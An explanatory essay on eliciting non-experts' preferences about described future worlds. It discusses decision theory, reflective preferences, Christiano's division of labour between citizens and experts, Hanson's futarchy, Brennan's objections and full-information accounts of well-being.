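# Eliciting reflective preferences about possible future worlds from people without subject-matter expertise

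## Preferring an outcome and judging the policy that leads to it

Eliciting preferences about future worlds means giving people descriptions of what their society might be like some decades from now and recording which they would prefer. The procedure can be, for example, a questionnaire, an interview or a weekend of group discussion. Most participants have no training in economics, energy or technology, and they do not need any, because nobody asks them how to reach the future they choose.

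Governments that plan decades ahead can use people's answers. In 2014 the Welsh government asked citizens what kind of country they wanted to leave to their children and grandchildren. The replies helped shape seven long-term goals in a 2015 law, as the first Future Generations Commissioner for Wales recalled in the Oman Observer. The European Commission worked with "snapshots" of several imagined futures before it released a strategy on fairness between generations in March 2026; the EU Policy Lab's *Envisioning intergenerational fairness* (2025) describes these snapshots. Portugal is drawing up national scenarios and a vision for 2050, according to the School of International Futures' *Future Generations Summit* (2026). Researchers who study the long-term future also want to know people's preferences, because some widely held goals probably conflict and someone has to say which should take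 priority.

### Worlds and policies

A described world is an account of a possible future state of society, given to a person to evaluate without the taxes, subsidies, laws or other policies that might produce it. In a very short example, most people in 2060 work 24 hours a week, homes are cheap to heat, foreign holidays are rare and expensive, and forest covers twice as much land as it does now. An outcome preference is a ranking of described worlds by how much a person wants them. Someone who reads two such accounts and says which world they want has stated one. The preference need not be selfish, since a person can want the 2060 world for the sake of people not yet born.

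A policy preference ranks actions or laws, and it depends partly on beliefs about what they would cause. This makes it hard to infer which outcomes people want from the policies they support. A man who tells a pollster that he opposes a carbon tax may dislike the low-carbon world its supporters hope for, or he may want that world as much as they do but think the tax will fail to bring it about.

Decision theory, the study of how beliefs and desires should combine in a choice, has a standard way of pulling the two apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats outcomes as things people want for their own sake and acts as things people want for what they lead to. The value of an act is then its expected utility, a weighted average of the values of its possible outcomes. With policies as the acts and described worlds as the outcomes, the formula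 is:

V(policy) = Σ P(world | policy) × v(world)

To calculate a policy's expected value, one lists possible worlds so that exactly one of them will come about, multiplies each world's probability under the policy by how much the person values that world, and adds up the products. Estimating the probabilities takes expertise, and even economists, engineers and climate scientists who spend careers on them still get them wrong. The elicitation is meant to find out the person's values, though philosophers dispute whether an untrained person is the right source for them. In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a form of government based on this split, in which voters define national welfare and betting markets estimate which policies would raise it.

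Suppose only two worlds are possible, X and Y, and a citizen values X at 10 and Y at 6. Experts think policy A would lead to X with probability 0.7 and policy B with probability 0.2. Later they find a flaw in A and lower their estimate of its chance of leading to X to 0.1.

| Policy | Chance of X | Chance of Y | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, first estimate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 |
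| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 |
| A, revised estimate | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 |

Policy A is the better choice under the first estimate, and policy B is better under the revised one. The citizen still prefers outcome X to outcome Y as strongly as before. But if she follows the experts, a pollster who asked her about A and B in both months would report that she had changed her mind.

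### When a ranking is enough

In this example, the citizen only has to say that she prefers X to Y, because the exact values of 10 and 6 don't affect the verdicts. With only two worlds, every policy scores 6 plus 4 times its chance of X, so the policy with the better chance of X always wins. The verdicts would be the same if she had valued Y at 9 or at 1.

With a third possible world, knowing how someone ranks the outcomes may not be enough to tell which policy is better for her. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a walker decides whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She most prefers being dry with free hands, then being dry and burdened, then being wet. If she values these at 10, 5 and 0, carrying the umbrella has an expected value of 5 and leaving it has an expected value of 4. If she values them at 8, 4 and 2, the expected values are 4 for carrying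 it and 4.4 for leaving it, so the better choice changes even though her ranking is the same. Real policies could lead to many different worlds, so a researcher who wants to choose among policies using people's outcome preferences often needs to know how much they prefer one world to another, as well as the order.

The classic way to measure how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another is to offer gambles. Frank Ramsey proposed this method in 1926, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed it in 1944, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains it with three holiday destinations. The same method works for possible worlds. Suppose a citizen prefers world X to world Y, and prefers both to a bad world, Z. The interviewer sets the value of X at 10 and Z at 0, then asks her to compare Y for certain with a gamble that yields either X or Z. The interviewer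 varies the odds until she has no preference between them. If that happens when the chance of X is 0.6, then Y is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

These numbers can't be compared between people, because the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Two citizens may both put X at 10 even though one would love to see it happen and the other only thinks it the least bad option. The inference also assumes that people judge gambles by their average value, and many do not. In a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais introduced in the 1950s, many people choose a certain $2,400 over a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people then prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No assignment of values to the sums of money gives both chosen options the higher average value. A citizen with this preference for certainty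 could put Y at 6 partly because the question offered Y as the sure thing.

### What policy polls pick up

Most opinion research on public affairs asks about policies, so the answers combine how likely people think various outcomes are with how much they value them. Climate policy is a well-studied example. *Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 40,000 people in 20 countries. In each country, roughly three-quarters or more agreed that climate change is an important problem and that their country should act on it. Support for specific policies was much lower. In the high-income countries, 58% supported a green infrastructure programme, 43% a ban on combustion-engine cars, and 37% a carbon tax whose revenue goes back to people as cash.

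Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also showed short videos to randomly chosen groups. A video about the damage climate change would do in the viewer's country made people more willing to sign a petition and give money, but barely changed their support for the policies. A five-minute video explaining how the three policies work, including their drawbacks, had a much larger effect. It raised support for the carbon tax in every country except Mexico, on average by 27% of the level among people who saw no video. The share who thought poorer people would gain from the tax rose from 30% to 47%. In the terms of the formula, the video changed what people expected the tax to do, and their policy preference changed as a result.

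The study does not prove that everyone wants the same future and disagrees only about how to reach it. Respondents can agree that their country "should take measures" without considering any trade-offs, but they would have to consider them to rank two worlds that differ in heating bills, jobs and travel as well as in temperature.

On taxes, values seem to explain more of the disagreement. *Perceptions, Mindsets and Beliefs Shaping Policy Views* (Stantcheva, 2024) reviews surveys of Americans on income and estate tax. Democrats and Republicans differed at every step of the reasoning, from how much a tax rise discourages work to whether inheriting wealth is fair. Views about redistribution and fairness, together with trust in government, explained much of the gap between the parties. A video about the economic costs of taxation had little effect on its own, while one about who gains and who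 loses increased support for progressive taxes. Values and predictions are still hard to separate here, because who gains and who loses is a fact about consequences, and trust in government is partly a prediction about whether the state will spend the money well. Stantcheva also treats partisanship as an influence on every other judgement. If she is right, people's estimates of what a policy would do are not independent of what they want. Asking people about described worlds removes the need to predict a policy's effects, but party loyalty may still influence their answers.

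### Raw and reflective preferences

Even when a question leaves out the policy, people may give it more or less thought. Suppose the citizen reaches X and Y halfway through a long online survey and picks Y within ten seconds, because the description of X mentions shared cars and she likes her own. That is her raw preference, the answer a person gives immediately, without added information or time. The next day she works out what the shorter working week in X would mean for the years when her parents need care, notices that she had skipped the paragraph on housing, and picks X. This is closer to a reflective preference, which is what a person prefers after understanding the options, weighing reasons and checking that their views are consistent.

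Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, use the distinction to sort methods of consulting the public. On their account, an ordinary poll gathers "raw" opinions that respondents have neither examined critically nor had to justify to anyone. The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll in response. It surveys a random sample before and after the participants read balanced material, question experts and discuss the issue in groups. Revel and Pénigaud point out that the result describes a hypothetical public that is better informed and has discussed the issue more than the actual public. They also stress that the setting in which people form a preference helps to shape it, in a discussion group as much as in a questionnaire.

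Some raw answers may not reflect any earlier preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether a person should even be able to compare a world in which two more people learn to read with one in which two more people live to sixty. Many thoughtful people would say they have no view. A respondent given two boxes ticks one anyway, and may form a constructed preference, which develops while answering and so depends on how the question was asked. This is probably common with unfamiliar futures, which few people have had reason to rank.

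People can check their own preferences for consistency fairly mechanically. Suppose someone prefers world X to world Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If they would pay a little for each swap to a world they like better, they could go from Z to Y to X and back to Z, ending where they began with less money. Decision theorists call this a money pump. Although nobody can trade whole societies, a cycle like this gives the person a reason to reconsider the three comparisons, but it doesn't show which one to give up.

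### Three tests of an informed preference

More thought does not help much if the person is thinking about the wrong thing. A preference for an outcome is informed enough to guide decisions when it passes tests of comprehension, stability and coverage.

Comprehension means that the person understands the description. Someone who thinks "net zero emissions" means that nobody may burn anything will sincerely rank a world the researcher never described. Tick-box answers don't reveal such misreadings, so the researcher has to ask the person to restate the description in their own words or to say what an ordinary working day would be like in that world.

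A stable preference survives changes of wording and further reflection. The reference article *Decision Theory* lists frame invariance among the core principles of rational choice: how someone describes the consequences of an act should make no difference to how the act is evaluated. The article adds that people often violate this principle. One description of a future might be that 95% of people who want a job have one, and another that 5% of them don't. Both describe the same labour market, so a person who prefers a rival world under the second description but not the first has no settled ranking of the two worlds. A person who changes their mind after hearing a new reason had more reflecting to do, and their preference can still be stable if it eventually stops changing.

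Coverage is mostly a requirement on the description, which must include anything that would change the person's mind. It can omit almost everything else, since no text could list every fact about a society. The omission most likely to matter is how the world came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a description of an outcome can include how it arose, and even the character of the act that produced it, if people care about those things. Suppose the citizen values X at 10 when voters chose it and at 3 when a government imposed it by force. If policy A can reach X only by force, then on the experts' first estimate A scores 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 6, or 3.9. That is lower than B's 6.8, provided B would reach X by consent. Nobody should use the citizen's answer of "X" to defend A if the description left out how X came about.

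This way of adding detail to descriptions can be taken too far. If any detail may count as part of the outcome, any set of choices can look consistent, even a money pump, because one can always say that the person was comparing slightly different things each time. A workable rule is to add a feature when people say, or their answers show, that it would change their ranking. A researcher can show that a description omits something important by supplying the missing fact and seeing the preference reverse. Showing that a description omits nothing important is harder, because the decisive fact may be one that nobody has thought of. Full-information accounts are philosophical theories on which what is good for a person is what they would want if fully informed and reasoning well. They avoid this difficulty by imagining that nothing is missing, but people who write survey descriptions have to decide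 what to leave out.

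## The case for letting non-experts judge ends, and the objections

Philosophers have long argued that people can judge a result without knowing how to produce it. In the third book of the *Politics*, Aristotle asks whether ordinary citizens should elect officials and call them to account. He considers the objection that politics is like medicine, where only a physician can judge whether another physician has treated a patient well. He answers that ordinary people may judge better together than a few excellent people do, just as a feast many people contribute to can be better than one a single host pays for. He adds that in some crafts the user judges the product better than the maker does. The head of a household judges a house better than the builder does, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter does, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook does.

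Aristotle's guest and pilot are qualified to judge because the guest has eaten the meal and the pilot has steered the ship. People who choose between described worlds have not lived in them. The comparison therefore works best for parts of a future that people already know from daily life, such as long commutes, cold homes or caring for a parent, and is weaker for a way of life that nobody has tried.

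The American philosopher John Dewey, in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), used a similar comparison to argue against government by experts. The wearer of a shoe knows best "that it pinches and where it pinches", even if the shoemaker knows better how to fix it. Dewey thought that experts who become a separate class lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve. In his view, experts should discover and publish the facts on which policies depend, and everyone else needs only the ability to judge what those facts mean for shared concerns. He also thought that secrecy, propaganda and missing information were spoiling public judgement, and that nobody could tell how well ordinary people could judge until this changed.

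People's discomfort with their society is good evidence that something is wrong now, but weaker evidence about which of two alternatives they would like. Millions of people also have to share the same society, so someone needs a way to settle what happens when it suits some of them and hurts others.

### Christiano's division of labour

The philosopher Thomas Christiano has tried to supply one. In his chapter of *Deliberative Systems* (2012), citizens choose a society's "basic aims", while legislators, officials and experts find the means. Basic aims are all the things people value for their own sake, together with the trade-offs between them. They can include limits on what the state may do as well as goals for it to pursue. Christiano explained part of his reasoning more fully in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015), a set of replies to critics. His argument has five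 premises:

1. Making law and policy is full-time work, and most citizens have other jobs. This has nothing to do with talent, since a physicist also struggles with the details of an economic theory.
2. People come to understand values and their own interests in the course of everyday life, so choosing aims takes less expertise than designing laws.
3. No expert on values has the whole public's acceptance. An individual may recognise that someone else is wiser, but a state that officially gave the wise more power would be publicly favouring some people's interests.
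4. A person's background and interests influence their choice of aims much more than they influence a scientific theory. Each person therefore has more reason to want a vote on aims than a vote on economic models.
5. If everyone else in the political system faithfully pursues the aims that citizens choose, then citizens control the society.

Christiano expects citizens to choose between packages of aims that political parties put together. Legislators bargain over the packages, and experts work out which trade-offs are real. Experts also limit which theories policymakers may rely on, because a theory must have substantial support among specialists. Christiano claims that a democracy can work like this, and leaves it to social scientists to find out whether any democracy does.

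Only the claim about everyday life concerns people's competence to choose aims. The claims that no moral expert is generally accepted and that people's interests are at stake concern fairness, and they would support an equal say even if most people chose aims badly. A government that elicits preferences to give citizens a fair say can therefore rely on the fairness claims, but a researcher who treats the answers as evidence of which future would be good for people needs the competence claim to be true.

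### Futarchy

In futarchy, Hanson's proposed form of government, voters also choose the ends, but betting markets determine the means. He sets out the details in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2007).

First, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare. They could start from gross domestic product and add measures of health, leisure, happiness, inequality and the environment. Suppose their index stands at 100 today, and traders can buy an asset that in ten years will pay $1 for every point on the index. Somebody then proposes a policy, such as a tax on land. The exchange opens two markets in the asset, one conditional on the tax becoming law and the other on it not becoming law. Once the decision is known, it cancels all trades in the market whose condition failed and returns the money.

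If the asset sells for $112 in the market conditional on the tax and $108 in the market conditional on no tax, traders expect the tax to raise the index by about four points, ignoring interest. Under Hanson's basic rule, the proposal becomes law when market prices clearly imply that it would raise welfare. Ten years later, officials publish the index, and whoever holds the asset collects the money. In the expected-value formula, the representatives supply the values and the traders estimate the weighted average.

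Hanson trusts these estimates because anyone who sees a mistake in the price can make money by correcting it, while people who only think they know better lose money and eventually stop trading. He cites a study in which betting markets came closer than major national polls to US presidential election results in 451 of 596 comparisons. An election, however, ends on a fixed date with a count of votes. Hanson acknowledges that markets may do worse at pricing broad aggregates over long periods, which would include a national welfare index ten years from now.

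Futarchy does little to help people form good aims. Hanson said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy combines values and information, and that he wants to change how it handles information and "leave the value part alone". But futarchy makes the value part harder, because representatives have to put everything that matters into one formula before anyone trades. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy warns that they might do this badly, and compares futarchy with "predictocracy", in which people evaluate a policy's effects years after it became law. Like Aristotle's guest judging a meal, these evaluators judge the result after the fact, but they may make systematic errors of their own. The post leaves open which errors would be worse.

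### Policies that pass for goals

Hanson has asked people what should go into the formula. *Seek What Outcomes Via Futarchy?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, reports 25 polls on the social network X, from which he calculated relative weights for 32 possible outcomes. Protecting freedoms came first. He wanted to know, among other things, whether people would put their favourite policies into the measure instead of the results they hoped those policies would bring. He thought seven of the 32 items looked like strategies for achieving something else on the list, and three of those seven were among the top seven overall.

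Fertility, which ranked just behind population, appears to be one of the suspected strategies. A respondent might want more births because she values large families, or because she expects a shrinking population to damage the economy. Hanson allows that people may value all seven items directly, and a weight does not indicate which reason a respondent had. The ranking is also poor evidence of what most people want, because the polls drew unusually few responses and people who answer an economist's questions on X are not a representative sample of the public. Even a perfect sample would not show why respondents voted for fertility.

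A researcher could test whether a respondent wants more births for their own sake by describing two worlds that match in population, income and how content people are with their families, but with more births in one and more immigration in the other. If the respondent no longer minds which world she gets, she probably wanted births as a means. If she still prefers the world with more births, she may value births in themselves. But she may also prefer it because she dislikes immigration or assumes some effect that neither description mentions, so the researcher would need to ask a follow-up question.

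If the welfare formula rewards a means rather than an end, traders will favour policies that increase it even after it has stopped serving its purpose. Representatives could exploit this. In his paper on futarchy, Hanson imagines a legislature that wants a particular road and gives building it a large weight in the formula, so that traders have to agree that the road would raise "welfare". He suggests that courts could strike down such definitions, but thinks the outcome might often depend on whether the public finds them scandalous.

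### Can citizens tell whether anyone pursued their aims?

The philosopher Jason Brennan criticised Christiano's scheme in his book *Against Democracy* and in *Values-Only Voting?* (2017), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians. He agrees with Christiano that citizens know too little to choose policies. He argues that they therefore also know too little to tell how well legislators have pursued citizens' aims.

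Brennan compares the scheme to a yacht whose owner picks the destination while the captain does the sailing. The owner can see whether he has arrived in Bermuda or Haiti, but voters have no such check. Suppose they elect a Full Employment Party, and four years later unemployment has doubled. The party may have failed, or conditions may have been so bad that every alternative would have led to even more unemployment. To know which, voters would need the social science that Christiano admits they lack. They could ask experts, but if they were good at telling which experts to believe, they would hardly need Christiano's scheme. Brennan adds that citizens who leave all the means to legislators may get even worse at judging them.

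Christiano relies on four mechanisms to keep legislators and experts in line. The first is solidarity, which lets people who share aims, such as members of the same party, trust each other without constant checking. The second is overlapping understanding. An economist can explain most of an argument to a policy analyst, who can explain it to a politician or journalist, who can explain some of it to everyone else. The third is competition, which gives each party a reason to expose its rivals' mistakes. The fourth is sanctions, since economists can lose the respect of their colleagues and politicians can lose office.

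Christiano at first thought it was enough for these mechanisms to work, whether or not citizens could see that they did. Prijić-Samaržija argued in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy* (2015) that Christiano's account needed more than reliable mechanisms. Christiano conceded this and now accepts that citizens need reasonable confidence that someone is pursuing their aims. He thinks the same four mechanisms can provide that confidence, because "alarm bells" will ring when a party depends on seriously deficient science.

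This answers only part of Brennan's objection. Voters would learn from an alarm that the Full Employment Party had used economics that no respectable economist accepts, but not whether the party had done as well as possible. Where experts disagree, Christiano allows politicians to act on any theory with substantial support, even if they cannot say why they prefer it. Citizens get protection against gross incompetence, provided that parties and interest groups represent every part of society. Christiano says they plainly do not in his own society.

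Brennan's objection concerns what happens after people have stated their aims, so it gives no reason to doubt that they can choose between described worlds. A detailed description may help with monitoring by letting people compare the result with what they asked for. But they cannot see the world that a different policy would have produced.

### Bias and muddled thinking about values

Brennan also doubts that people are competent to choose aims. Party loyalty distorts their views about right and wrong as well as about facts. They have little incentive to think carefully about either, since one vote almost never decides an election.

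Christiano accepts that people are biased and makes this part of his argument for democracy. People see justice from within their own limited experience, so if some had no vote, other people's biases would decide what happened to them. Experts are biased too. Holst and Molander, in *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise*, point out that an expert may be committed in advance for or against markets, and that the way researchers set up a problem can quietly favour some values over others. Letting specialists choose aims would therefore replace the public's biases with those of a narrower group.

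Equal votes do less to correct some other distortions. Ivanković, in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* (2015), grants for the sake of argument that citizens know their own values, but doubts that they always express them correctly, since a change of wording can change their answers. Christiano agreed that this can threaten the heart of democratic decision-making and said he had more work to do on it. He hopes that open argument between opposing sides will make manipulation harder. That seems plausible when each side offers its own wording and people hear both. But biases cancel out in a vote only if they push people in different directions. If one description of a future pushes nearly everyone the same way, asking more people won't correct the bias and will make the wrong answer look more certain.

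Brennan's evidence that many people reason poorly about values comes from the classroom. He and Christiano have watched students in introductory courses fail to grasp the most basic issues in political philosophy, even though their grades depended on it. He adds that these students are among America's intellectual elite.

An exam in political philosophy tests whether students can state and defend a principle. Someone who fails it may still know that she would take a smaller income for more time with her children. The skills it tests are more relevant when she has to decide who should bear a burden. If she thinks it unfair for flood defences to protect only rich towns, she needs to notice when another part of her preferred world is unfair in the same way, and many people will need help doing so.

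Holst and Molander think that experts could help with moral questions. Drawing on the philosopher Peter Singer, they argue that a person who knows the concepts and arguments and has time to think will reach well-founded moral conclusions more often than someone without that knowledge and time. They distinguish a modest kind of moral expert, who clarifies what a value means, traces what follows from it and points out conflicts, from an ambitious kind, who argues for a particular ranking of values. An interviewer can give the modest kind of help and still leave the choice to the respondent. If a philosopher ranked the worlds for the respondent, the public would have to agree on which philosopher to trust, and Christiano's third premise is that people will not agree on this.

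### Abstract goals and whole worlds

Brennan's remaining objection is that people cannot rank aims sensibly unless they know what they would have to give up for each one. Parties offer things like more growth or more environmental protection rather than pure principles, and a voter needs to know how much of one she would lose by choosing the other.

In Christiano's scheme, citizens decide on "trade-off schedules" for aims that conflict, and experts find out which conflicts actually arise. A complete schedule for income and air quality would specify how much income a citizen would give up for each improvement in air quality, at every level of both. Hardly anyone has worked this out, and most of the entries would never matter. Even one number can be hard to judge in the abstract. In his polls, Hanson asked how much less a benefit should count for each year of waiting, and the median answer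 was 2.1%. At that rate, a benefit thirty years from now counts for a little over half as much as the same benefit today, and one a hundred years from now counts for an eighth as much. Some respondents who chose that rate might not accept what it implies for their great-grandchildren.

Asking people to compare whole worlds avoids much of this difficulty because each world already includes the trade-offs. Suppose that in world P average incomes in 2060 are 30% higher than today and air pollution kills as many people as it does now, while in world Q incomes are 20% higher and air pollution kills half as many. A man who says growth matters more to him than the environment may still choose Q, because the general question left out how much growth he would give up and how many lives that would save. When he compares P with Q, he only has to decide whether halving the deaths is worth the lost income.

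His answer also holds despite some mistakes about what is possible. If economists later find that no policy could achieve Q, he would still prefer it to P. A preference for "growth first" is less secure, since he may hold it only because he greatly overestimates the cost of clean air.

This still requires expertise, since somebody has to know which worlds to offer. Suppose engineers could achieve world R, where incomes are 28% higher and air pollution kills half as many people as now. If the researchers don't know this and offer only P and Q, the man who picks Q appears to endorse a sacrifice that nobody needs to make. In Brennan's terms, he is still ignorant of an opportunity cost. But a few researchers can now correct the mistake for everyone, and critics can read the descriptions and complain, whereas with abstract goals each citizen would have to discover the mistake alone.

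Researchers who write the worlds gain some power, because they can steer the result by leaving out an attractive option. Christiano's remedy for bias among experts would help here too. He wants parties and interest groups from every part of society to have their own experts, partly because members of a group notice problems that outside researchers miss. Rival teams could likewise write the worlds, and each could check whether the others had left out something possible.

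Abstract goals do have one advantage, since people can apply them to situations nobody has described. A preference for Q over P covers only that pair, unless the researcher makes assumptions about how the same person would weigh other amounts of income and pollution. If worlds vary in ten features with three levels each, there are 59,049 possible worlds, too many for anyone to compare.

On balance, asking people to choose between whole worlds answers Brennan's objection about trade-offs better than asking them to rank goals. This conclusion rests mostly on reasoning about the two kinds of question. Hanson's poll is consistent with it, since several of his respondents' apparent goals may have been means, but he didn't ask the same people to choose between worlds. A direct test would have people do both, tell them what they would have to give up for each choice, and see which answers they changed.

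### Facts inside value judgements

Brennan also doubts how far anyone can separate questions of value from questions of fact, and the two do mix in practice. Holst and Molander give the example of regulating a toxin. Chemists and doctors can study what it does, but someone has to decide which harms count, whether it matters who suffers them, and how many studies are enough to establish a harm. These are partly value judgements, although they can look like technical details.

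Holst and Molander nevertheless think the separation is possible. Facts alone can't determine what people ought to do, and once somebody has decided what counts as a harmful effect, measuring it is mostly a job for scientists. They also argue that a few hard cases don't show that every case is hard.

Anyone who writes descriptions of future worlds faces the same problem. "The tap water is safe" hides a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, whereas "Tap water makes one person in a million ill each year" leaves that judgement to the reader. The writer also has to decide whether to mention a harm that scientists suspect but haven't established. Mentioning it may cause a false alarm, and leaving it out may hide a real danger, so this decision is a value judgement too. The writer can't avoid this judgement, but can include the suspected harm, say how uncertain it is, and see whether it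 changes anyone's choice.

Factual beliefs also affect the values people report. Ivanković takes an example from the philosopher Emma Bullock, in which a Muslim patient sincerely committed to his fast refuses an intravenous drip because he thinks it would break the fast, although on Bullock's account it would not under religious doctrine. A citizen may similarly reject a described world because she mistakenly thinks nuclear reactors can explode like bombs. An interviewer who asks why she rejected it can correct the mistake and ask her to choose again. If she still says no, her objection is more likely to be about values.

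### Caring how a world comes about

A description of a possible world can include whether voters chose it or a government imposed it, but some other things people care about in the process are harder to include as part of an outcome. Rights, fairness and consent each raise a different difficulty.

Hanson suggests that officials could count violations of basic rights and give them a large negative weight in the measure of welfare. This would suit someone who sees violations as very bad events. Suppose each violation lowers the index by 10 points, and the police could prevent five wrongful killings by framing an innocent man. Framing him would leave the index 40 points higher than not framing him. Many people would still say that the police must not do it. They treat the right as a limit on what the state may do, which no total can outweigh, and Christiano's definition of basic aims allows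 such limits. Hanson's other suggestion, that courts could reject policies that violate stated rights, fits this view better. Protecting freedoms topped his list of 32 outcomes, but a relative weight cannot show whether respondents would ever allow a government to sacrifice one freedom to protect others. An interviewer could ask them directly what a government must never do, even to reach the world they prefer.

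The fairness of the process is harder to describe as an outcome. Christiano thinks citizens use democracy to pursue the results they want, but also value it because it treats them as equals when they disagree about results. The philosopher Richard Arneson has argued that an autocrat who produced just outcomes would treat people equally enough. Christiano replies that people disagree about justice and are biased in their own favour, so anyone without a say would have good reason to think their interests counted for less.

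Jeffrey defends a limited form of expert rule but regards the loss of political inclusion as a strong objection to it. In *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, she argues that institutions such as public health bodies should have authority within their own fields because they produce better results than ordinary democratic decision-making. She answers the objection by proposing that these institutions issue only directives that give citizens several options, so that people can still deliberate, choose and contest.

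Acting on an elicitation also raises a problem of consent, because a person who tells a researcher that she prefers world X has not authorised anyone to bring it about. If 60% of respondents prefer X, the other 40% may still expect a chance to argue against it, vote against it and try to reverse it later. Describing X as a world adopted by free vote does not solve this, because a government that cited the survey to introduce X by decree would not be giving respondents the world they picked.

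## What would make a preference about an unfamiliar world well informed

People choosing between two described worlds never know everything about either, but full-information accounts involve an imagined chooser who does. Philosophers developed these accounts mainly to explain what is good for an individual, starting from ordinary cases in which getting what one wants turns out badly. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), the philosopher David Sobel imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would make her unhappy. He also supposes that he himself would love pineapple if he tasted it but has no wish to try it.

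People can make both mistakes about a society. A man might choose a world of small villages because he pictures quiet evenings and forgets how far away the hospital is. He might also reject a world where neighbours share kitchens, even though he would have liked the company.

### Three ways to idealise a preference

In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed a test for individual desires. The person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind the available facts that bear on a desire and sees whether the desire survives. Brandt called this "cognitive psychotherapy" and defined it as the "whole process of confronting desires with relevant information" (quoted in Murphy 1999). He considered a desire irrational if it cannot survive this process. The process requires only ordinary logic, and nobody else comments on whether the desire is a good one.

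Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises the professor to ask which job he would prefer after cognitive psychotherapy. Suppose only his dread of the city keeps him from accepting, and the dread comes from one miserable holiday there when he was nine. He would remind himself how little that week had to do with living and working there, and the dread might fade. Someone who rejects a described world because of its shared cars could do the same if her dislike of them comes from one filthy hire car.

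Some desires persist only because they are hard to change. A person with a phobia of flying can review the accident statistics every day for a year and still be afraid. A wish to live in a society with a servant class might also persist after someone has considered every relevant fact, and it would then be rational by Brandt's test.

Peter Railton used an imaginary adviser to judge a person's preferences. In a 1986 passage quoted in Philosophy, Etc.'s *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), he calls the actual person A and the adviser A+. A+ is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and with knowledge of every fact about A's mind, body, history and circumstances. A+ also makes no mistakes in working out how to get what he wants. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position.

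This last step matters because A+ may have become a very different person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. That self's wish to work on a hard proof has little to do with what would be good for the labourer. Similarly, A+ knows every street and has no use for a map, but he would want A to have one when A is lost. Railton's adviser is still a version of the same person, rather than an outside expert.

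Shemmer objects that Railton never explains how A+ should decide what to want for A. A man may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but for his own benefit rather than his neighbour's. If A+ no longer shares A's goals, his wishes for A could be similarly self-interested. Requiring A+ to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means promoting well-being, which the account is supposed to define. Shemmer proposes instead that A+ give only advice whose justification would be clear to someone A has good reason to trust. He thinks this makes the account coherent but no longer consistent with ordinary ideas of well-being.

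John Rawls set a standard that is much easier to meet, though his concern was justice rather than one person's good. *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) describes the people whose moral judgements are worth using as evidence. They need normal intelligence, the general knowledge of an average intelligent person and the facts of the case, but no training in ethics. They must also be open-minded, aware of their own prejudices and able to imagine each interest at stake as if it were their own. Rawls counted a judgement only if the judge had nothing to gain or lose, had heard all sides and felt certain. Other competent judges also had to have decided similar cases the same way at other times.

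By 1971 Rawls had a method for testing such judgements against principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that a person looks for general principles that fit her considered judgements, and where they conflict she revises one or the other until they agree. In the "wide" version she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant scientific findings. Suppose a woman rejects a world in which city taxpayers pay for flood defences in remote villages, but believes that a state should protect everyone from dangers they did not choose. She can narrow the principle, change her mind about the world, or look for a difference she had overlooked between this case and those the principle covers. She decides which to do, and arguments affect the result only if they convince her.

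Brandt objected that confidence in a belief is no evidence that the belief is credible, so a person could end up with a coherent set of prejudices. Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium reply that it requires people to consider every serious argument against each of their prejudices. This makes them more likely to notice a prejudice, though some will keep it anyway.

Rawls's 1951 article has a restriction that is more troubling for described worlds, since it excludes all hypothetical cases. Rawls wanted people to judge problems they knew from ordinary life and had had a chance to think about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not list this restriction among the conditions of his later account, but his reason for it still applies when someone judges a society unlike any they have seen.

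### What the extra information is for

The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should want to improve the desires first. He compares desires to a watch. People fix a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch's reading settled the time, there would be nothing to fix. Enoch concludes that improving desires makes sense only if some things are good whether or not anyone wants them.

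Sobel replies with the example of a test to find which ice cream flavour someone likes best. The testers have her clean her palate between flavours, and they vary the order. They don't need to know in advance which flavour is the right answer, because they only want her to taste each one accurately. In his view, information about a possible life similarly helps someone see that life accurately. If a desire depends on a false picture of something, it is in a sense not a desire for that thing.

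His reply also fits the coverage test, since forming an accurate impression of what each option would be like requires far less than knowing every fact about it. Someone comparing a world with cheap electricity to one with expensive electricity needs to know how warm the homes are, but she can ignore battery chemistry unless it affects something she cares about.

### Comparing many lives from one viewpoint

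Railton's adviser needs an accurate impression of every life A could lead. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this requirement makes the approach unworkable. He later illustrated the problem with first kisses. Someone who has experienced many kisses can't experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone would, so nobody could know what all of their possible first kisses would be like.

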